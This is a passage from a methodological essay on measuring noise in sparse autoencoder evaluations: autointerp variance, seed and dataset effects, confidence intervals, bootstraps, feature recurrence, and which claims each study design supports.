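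Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices cause more variance than SAE design. For detection on Pythia, they attribute 60% of the variance to the text collection, 20% to the draw and only 1% to the design. (Some percentages in their main text differ from those in their full table.)

These figures exaggerate the problem for anyone who compares average scores. The pipeline's share appears to include changes in individual latents' scores, which largely cancel in an average over 250 latents. The design's share can't include such changes, because a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another. In a rough calculation from the averages alone, the design accounts for about a third of the variance. The text collection still has a larger effect, so a detection gap of 0.02 between two papers that used different texts is weak evidence about their SAEs.

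Simulation, where a language model predicts how strongly a latent fires, was much less stable. One Pythia latent got nearly the same description in all five draws, something like "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its detection score was 0.650 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729.

The average simulation score also ranged widely across draws, from −0.124 to 0.522 on Pythia and from −0.128 to 0.459 on Apertus. The five draws ranked in the same order on both models. If the noise were independent for each latent, it would mostly cancel in an average over 239 latents on Pythia and 159 on Apertus, and the two orders would match by chance only once in 120 times. Something about each draw probably affected all latents alike, perhaps the texts used for scoring. Such an effect cancels when researchers score two SAEs on the same draw,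 but it could make a comparison between papers unreliable.

Rankings of individual latents are unreliable even within one pipeline. For simulation, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would. The overlap was little higher for detection, though ties may partly explain this. Each latent is scored on ten activating and ten other texts, so scores move in steps of 0.05 and many latents tie.

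This is consistent with the small standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin found for autointerp, because an average over 1,000 latents can be steady even when the scores of single latents vary. Researchers can use the average to compare two SAEs under one pipeline, but they shouldn't describe a latent as especially interpretable based on one draw.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top latents. They also want papers to name the text collection, the method for choosing examples and the model that writes the descriptions.

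### Which gaps are larger than the noise

The table applies these noise levels to results from earlier sections. For probing with one latent, the evaluation threshold for single scores is 0.035. For differences between training methods, the threshold is 0.072 with one run each and $2.27s$ with three runs each, where $s$ comes from the study's own seeds if available and is 0.026 otherwise.

| Comparison | Measure | Gap | Larger than the noise? |
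|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and ordinary SAE (Naihin and Stambler, three seeds each) | Probing, one latent | 0.146 | Yes, the threshold is about 0.059 |
| Fully trained SAE and frozen encoder (Korznikov and colleagues, three seeds each) | Probing, one latent | 0.083 | Yes, the threshold is about 0.047 |
| Fully trained SAE and frozen decoder (Korznikov and colleagues, three seeds each) | Probing, one latent | 0.029 | No, the threshold is about 0.047 |
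| SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens (Ghosh and colleagues, one run each) | Probing, one latent | 0.058 | Larger than evaluation noise, but not than training-seed noise |
| SAE from reproducible latents and ordinary SAE (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Probing, one latent | 0.017 | No |
| SAE from reproducible latents and ordinary SAE (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Interpretability | 0.032 | Larger than evaluation noise (0.016), training-seed noise unknown |

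These conclusions are approximate because the noise estimates come partly from other SAEs and models. A gap below the threshold doesn't show that two methods are equal. A test that compares methods dataset by dataset can detect differences below these thresholds, because it removes variation that both methods share.

The 0.02 gap in the opening example may or may not exceed the noise, depending on the benchmark and the claim. Between two particular SAEs, it would exceed evaluation noise on sae-probes and on sparse probing with five latents, but not on sparse probing with one. On sparse probing with one latent, a 0.02 gap from a single training run is too small to support the claim that SAEs in general beat logistic regression. It might be enough on sae-probes, because the training seed had much less effect there.

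## What a confidence interval must cover before one method is called better

A confidence interval shows how far a result might move if someone repeated the study, so its width should depend on what the repetition would change. If a second team downloads the same SAE and collects new test texts, only the texts differ. If the team also trains its own SAE, the latents differ too. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions, so it must account for every source of randomness that varies between them.

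### Which claim the interval is for

A claim can be about one published SAE or about the procedure that trained it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs* for BERT, an early Google language model that most researchers knew only through a few released copies. Claims about SAEs are often broader still, covering SAEs of every kind.

| Claim | What a repetition has to draw again |
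|---|---|
| This released SAE beats the baseline on these datasets | Test items, evaluation seed |
| This released SAE beats the baseline on tasks of this kind | Test items, evaluation seed, datasets |
| This training recipe beats the baseline on tasks of this kind | Test items, evaluation seed, datasets, training seed, data order, search for settings |
| SAEs in general beat the baseline | Everything in the row above, plus SAE design, language model and layer |

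The order of the training data affects which latents an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), two SAEs started from the same initial weights but saw the data in different orders. After training, only 30% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A study that varies the initial weights but keeps the data order fixed therefore misses part of the variation between runs.

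The baseline also needs repeating, because a new labelled sample would change even the weights of a logistic regression.

Bouthillier and colleagues warn that their methods for comparing training procedures don't apply to finished models, because researchers can then vary only the test data. The same limit applies to anyone who downloads an SAE.

### Seeds and datasets

Suppose a team trains $S$ SAEs from different seeds, tests each on the same $D$ datasets and subtracts the baseline's score every time. The gap for seed $s$ on dataset $d$ is

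$$g_{sd} = \delta + a_s + b_d + c_{sd}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the true average gap, $a_s$ is how much better or worse seed $s$ does on all datasets, and $b_d$ is how much dataset $d$ favours SAEs. The last term, the interaction, covers whatever is specific to one seed on one dataset. For example, a seed might happen to produce a latent that one dataset needs. Evaluation noise is also in this term. If the terms are independent, the mean gap has variance

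$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dataset}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{S\,D}.$$

Adding datasets shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.006 for seeds, 0.03 for datasets and 0.02 for the interaction. The last column shows what a team would get if it looked only at how the gap varies between datasets.

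| Seeds | Datasets | True standard error | Standard error from datasets alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 113 | 0.0069 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 113 | 0.0040 | 0.0029 |
| 10 | 113 | 0.0035 | 0.0029 |

With five datasets, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of datasets, and using a single seed adds little. With 113 datasets and a single seed, the team would report half the true error. Going from 113 datasets to 1,000 would cut the reported error by two thirds but the true error by only about a tenth.

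A confidence interval over the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues applies only to the SAEs they downloaded. It doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the SAEs were retrained with different seeds. Adding Gemma Scope SAEs from other layers wouldn't fix this, because they share a seed.

Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same problem for any choice that a study holds fixed. If single runs have variance $V$ and the fixed choice gives every pair of runs a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs has variance

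$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

As $k$ grows, this variance approaches $\rho V$ instead of zero. With $\rho = 0.1$, even a thousand runs estimate the mean less precisely than ten independent ones would.

In experiments on five machine-learning tasks, repeated runs that changed only the initial weights never gave a more precise estimate than about two fully independent runs, however many repeats there were. Also changing the data splits and data order made the estimate as precise as one from between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, with no extra computation. These runs still used the settings from a single hyperparameter search. Repeating the search for each of 100 runs would have taken 1,070 hours instead of 21.

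A team that tunes an SAE once and then trains it with ten seeds gets a good confidence interval for those settings, but the interval doesn't account for how much the result would change if the team tuned again.

### An example with three seeds and with ten

Suppose SAEs from three seeds score 0.842, 0.851 and 0.836 on one test set, and a deterministic baseline scores 0.835. The gaps are 0.007, 0.016 and 0.001, with a mean of 0.008 and a standard deviation of $s = 0.0075$. The 95% interval is

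$$0.008 \pm t_{0.025,\,2}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} = 0.008 \pm 4.30 \times 0.0044,$$

or about −0.011 to 0.027. All three SAEs beat the baseline, but the average SAE from this recipe could still be worse than it.

With ten seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 0.003 to 0.013, which is 3.5 times narrower than with three seeds. Averaging over more runs narrows it by a factor of 1.8. Estimating the standard deviation more precisely narrows it by another factor of 1.9, because the multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.26.

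A team that reported only its best seed would claim a lead of 0.016, twice the mean lead. The same selection effect occurs in a hyperparameter search. Publishing the best of the three SAEs is reasonable if the team scores it again on fresh data and claims only that this particular SAE is better. The team could also define its recipe as "train three SAEs and keep the best", but then the three runs count as one observation, and the team would need several more sets of three to compute an interval.

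Even the ten-seed interval covers only variation from retraining, because every SAE was evaluated on the same test set. If the test set has 1,000 items and the two methods disagree on 8% of them, the choice of items alone gives the gap a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.08/1000} = 0.009$, twice the standard error from three seeds. If the disagreements fall on the same items for every seed, a ten-seed interval that also covers the choice of test items runs from about −0.010 to 0.026. A larger test set would narrow this interval much more than training more SAEs would.

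Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a second criterion, based on how often one run of a method beats one run of its competitor. They recommend calling a method better if this probability is clearly above 0.5 and plausibly above 0.75. In the example, a new SAE would beat the baseline about 86% of the time if the mean and standard deviation were exact and the scores were normally distributed. Distinguishing a probability of 0.75 from 0.5, with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, takes about 29 runs of each method.

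One study used a simulation to compare criteria for calling one method better than another. Judging by a single run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and gave false positives in about 10% of cases with no real improvement. The study's own criterion, with 50 runs, reduced these rates to about 30% and 5%.

### Pairing

All these calculations use differences between two scores on the same dataset, and this pairing can matter more than the number of datasets. If two methods have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across datasets and their scores have correlation $r$, the gap has variance

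$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

Some datasets are harder than others for both methods, so the correlation $r$ between the two methods' scores is usually high. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across datasets and $r = 0.95$, the gap between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.032. Someone who ignored the pairing would use 0.141 and need 20 times as many datasets for the same precision.

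Seeds can't be paired between an SAE and logistic regression, because logistic regression has no seed. Runs of two SAE recipes can be paired by giving them the same data order and, often, the same initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever in doubt, since a useless pairing does no harm.

Pairing can show an improvement even when the ranges before and after a change overlap. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models from different seeds and measured how strongly each model's pronoun errors correlated with real gender differences between occupations. The correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. After a little further training on text with swapped pronouns, the range was 0.0 to 0.4. Comparing each model before and after this training showed that most had improved, with an average drop of 0.162 across the models (p = 0.001).

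### Resampling seeds

Many researchers use a bootstrap instead of a formula. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples at more than one level, and for $S$ seeds and $D$ datasets it could go as follows:

1. Draw $S$ of the trained SAEs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $D$ datasets in the same way, and use this draw for all the SAEs.
3. Compute the mean gap.
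4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing separate datasets for each SAE in step 2 would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat three SAEs on 113 datasets as if they had been tested on 339 different datasets.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar choice for texts written by several people. A clustered bootstrap resamples only the people, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples each person's texts and gives more conservative intervals.

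Sellam and colleagues tested what happens when a bootstrap leaves out a level. They compared their briefly retrained models with 25 new ones trained with swapped pronouns from the start. The correlation was 0.256 for the retrained models and 0.192 for the new ones.

| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| The 25 seeds | 0.005 |
| The 60 occupations in the test | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A team that resampled only the seeds would have announced a clear improvement.

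With three seeds, the bootstrap can't be trusted. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three SAEs from three with replacement, and one of them picks the worst SAE every time. That is 3.7% of draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the seeds runs from the worst seed to the best. In the example, this interval is 0.001 to 0.016, which excludes zero, although the $t$-interval includes it.

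Three runs all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time. If scores are symmetrically distributed, this nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 75% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, it contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time with five seeds and 90% with ten.

Sellam and colleagues prove that their bootstrap works as the numbers of seeds and test examples both grow, but this proof gives no guarantee for three seeds. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) reports more encouraging results for small samples. In its simulations with five rows and five columns, a bootstrap over both rows and columns was generally reliable, although 95% intervals from one analytic formula contained the true value only about 62% of the time.

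A possible reason is that a two-way bootstrap counts the interaction about three times: in the spread between rows, in the spread between columns and by itself. The extra width can make up for the small sample if the interaction is large, but not if most of the variation comes from the seeds. With three seeds and a deterministic baseline, the $t$-interval is safer, though it depends on the scores being roughly normal.

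### Thirty-six pairs from nine SAEs

The 36 pairs that Paulo and Belrose matched are not independent, because each of the nine SAEs appears in eight of them. Suppose the overlap of SAEs $i$ and $j$ is an average level plus an effect $u_i$ of one SAE, an effect $u_j$ of the other and something specific to the pair. The average over all pairs of $n$ SAEs then has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

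Treating the 36 pairs as independent would give the average a variance of $(2\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_{\text{pair}}^2)/36$, where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance from each SAE and $\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2$ is the variance specific to each pair. If all the variation comes from the individual SAEs, the correct variance is eight times larger, so the interval should be 2.8 times as wide. If half the variance between pairs comes from the individual SAEs, the interval should be 2.1 times as wide. One way to account for this is to leave out one SAE at a time and see how much the average changes.

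Treating latents as independent observations is a worse mistake. For the 42% overlap between Paulo and Belrose's first two SAEs, it would give a binomial interval of about ±0.5 percentage points, although EleutherAI's figure for a similar pair is 11 points higher. A pair of SAEs is only one observation for a claim about the training recipe, no matter how many latents each SAE has.

The same rule applies to steering, where a model may answer each prompt many times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates from 670 generated answers to 52 prompts and computes the interval as if there were 52 observations. For a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points instead of 4. This interval is cautious because answers to the same prompt differ somewhat.

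### How often a feature recurs

A claim about a feature needs a confidence interval for the feature's recurrence probability, the proportion of runs in which it recurs, which Gerasimov and colleagues estimate for each latent. The claim is specific to the matching rule and training recipe, since changing either would change the proportion.

If a latent recurs in all $n$ further runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the probability $p$ at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

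$$p^n = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Further runs with a match | 95% interval for the recurrence probability |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.03 to 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.29 to 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.47 to nearly 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| 0 of 8 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 to 1 |

(These are two-sided intervals. A one-sided bound, like the 0.74 given earlier for ten out of ten runs, is slightly higher, at 0.69 for eight out of eight.)

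A latent that recurs in eight out of eight runs very probably appears in most runs of the recipe, but it could still be missing from a third of them. Showing that a latent appears in at least 90% of runs takes about 36 further runs that all contain it. Finding the same latent in a second SAE is almost no evidence of how often it recurs.

The original SAE doesn't count as one of the runs, because the researcher found the latent there. The interval also assumes that the researcher picked the latent before checking the other runs. If 16,384 latents each had a recurrence probability of one half, about 64 of them would appear in all eight further runs by chance. A researcher who searched for the most reproducible latents and then reported "eight out of eight" would need new runs to confirm that result.

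### A design with three seeds per cell

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of SAE latents, which is the probability that a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 at three widths (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) and three values of $k$ (32, 64 and 128), with three seeds per combination. They treated each trained SAE as one observation, however many latents and paraphrases it contributed.

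For latents that fire rarely, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.591 and then 0.497 as $k$ rose. It varied only from 0.570 to 0.589 across widths. The table of these averages has no error bars, but other results in the paper suggest a standard deviation of about 0.036 between seeds.

The difference between two of the nine combinations, with three SAEs each, would have a standard error of 0.029. But each average for a value of $k$ includes nine SAEs, three at each width, so the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.017. The fall of 0.148 from $k = 32$ to $k = 128$ is nearly nine times that. The difference of 0.019 between widths could be noise, though width may still have an effect. Three seeds per combination can therefore be enough if the study averages over combinations and the effect is large.

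Huang and colleagues also compared a narrow SAE with $k = 32$ to a wide one with $k = 128$ after different amounts of training. They report a loss of sensitivity at every amount of training. The intervals in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

| Training tokens | Seeds for each SAE | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE | Loss, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 | 0.650 | 0.585 | 0.065 (0.013 to 0.117) |
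| 1 million | 3 | 0.779 | 0.748 | 0.031 (−0.048 to 0.110) |
| 200,000 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.009 (−0.057 to 0.075) |

Only the comparison with five seeds shows a clear loss.

The error bars also leave out the choice of texts. The five wide SAEs scored 0.585 ± 0.017 on 148 pairs of texts and paraphrases, but the same SAEs scored 0.467 ± 0.007 on a second collection of 1,712 pairs. That difference of 0.118 is several times larger than the error bars, because these cover only the seeds. (Another table in the paper lists 0.454 for what appear to be the same SAEs, without explaining the difference.)

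Comparing methods on the same texts removes much of this variation. Huang and colleagues propose an extra training objective to keep latents active on paraphrases. It raised sensitivity by 0.123 on the first collection, which they had also used to choose its settings, and by 0.088 on the second. The 95% interval for the second gain is about 0.06 to 0.12, which again covers only variation between seeds.

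This supports a claim about one recipe on one layer of GPT-2. On the first collection, with three seeds each, the gain was only 0.017 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.008 for Gemma-2-9B. More seeds on GPT-2 would narrow its interval but wouldn't show what happens on other models.

### The cost of retraining

One objection to requiring ten seeds is that few teams can afford to train ten copies of a large SAE. Most researchers would find it hard to train Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents even once. If journals and conferences demanded ten seeds, only rich laboratories could publish on the largest models.

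A team with a single large SAE could measure seed variation on small SAEs and use that standard deviation for the large one. Gerasimov and colleagues could train 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and each of Huang and colleagues' runs fits on one GPU. If ten small SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.0075, the large SAE would have to beat a deterministic baseline by about 0.017 for its lead to exceed seed noise.

Using small SAEs to estimate how much a large SAE varies across seeds works only if the large one varies as much as they do, which can be checked only by training several large ones. For feature overlap, the assumption can fail badly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the share of latents with a close counterpart in another seed rose with training and reached 0.198 after about 200 million activations. SAEs of the same size trained repeatedly on only 12,288 activations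 had an overlap of 0.00004. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that agreement between seeds lags behind reconstruction, including in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. A small study that stops once reconstruction looks good could therefore greatly underestimate how reproducible a fully trained SAE is.

Another option, which takes no extra work, is to make a narrower claim. A team with one SAE can report that this SAE beat the baseline, with an interval over datasets and test items. Many users of a public SAE don't need a broader claim.

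A third option is to share trained models. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 BERT models, each of which took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours in total. They released the models so that other researchers could study seed variation without training anything. A public collection of ten SAEs from independent seeds, even for one layer and one width, would let SAE researchers do the same. But studies that used it would all depend on the same ten runs, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between studies that each trained their own SAEs.

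### What each design supports

The wordings in the table assume that the result clearly exceeds the noise in the sources the study did vary.

| Study design | Strongest wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One released SAE, one dataset | "This SAE beats the baseline on texts like these." |
| One released SAE, 113 datasets | "This SAE beats the baseline on average over tasks like these." |
| Released SAEs from many layers that share a seed | "These SAEs beat the baseline at these layers." |
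| Two training seeds, as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | "Two runs gave similar results." |
| Three seeds, one recipe | "The recipe beats the baseline on these datasets", if the $t$-interval excludes zero, which takes a large gap |
| Three seeds in each of nine combinations, as in Huang and colleagues | "On this layer, changing $k$ has this effect, averaged over these widths." |
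| Ten seeds, many datasets, one search for settings | "With these settings, the recipe beats the baseline on average over tasks like these." |
| Ten seeds, many datasets, a new search for each seed | "The recipe, including its tuning, beats the baseline on average over tasks like these." |
| Several SAE designs, language models and layers, with several seeds each | "SAEs of these kinds beat the baseline on models like these." |
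| One SAE with a latent for a concept | "This SAE has a latent for the concept." |
| A latent chosen in advance that recurs in eight of eight further runs | "Most runs of this recipe learn a similar latent." |
| Nine SAEs, all 36 pairs matched | "SAEs from this recipe share this proportion of latents on average", with an interval based on nine runs |
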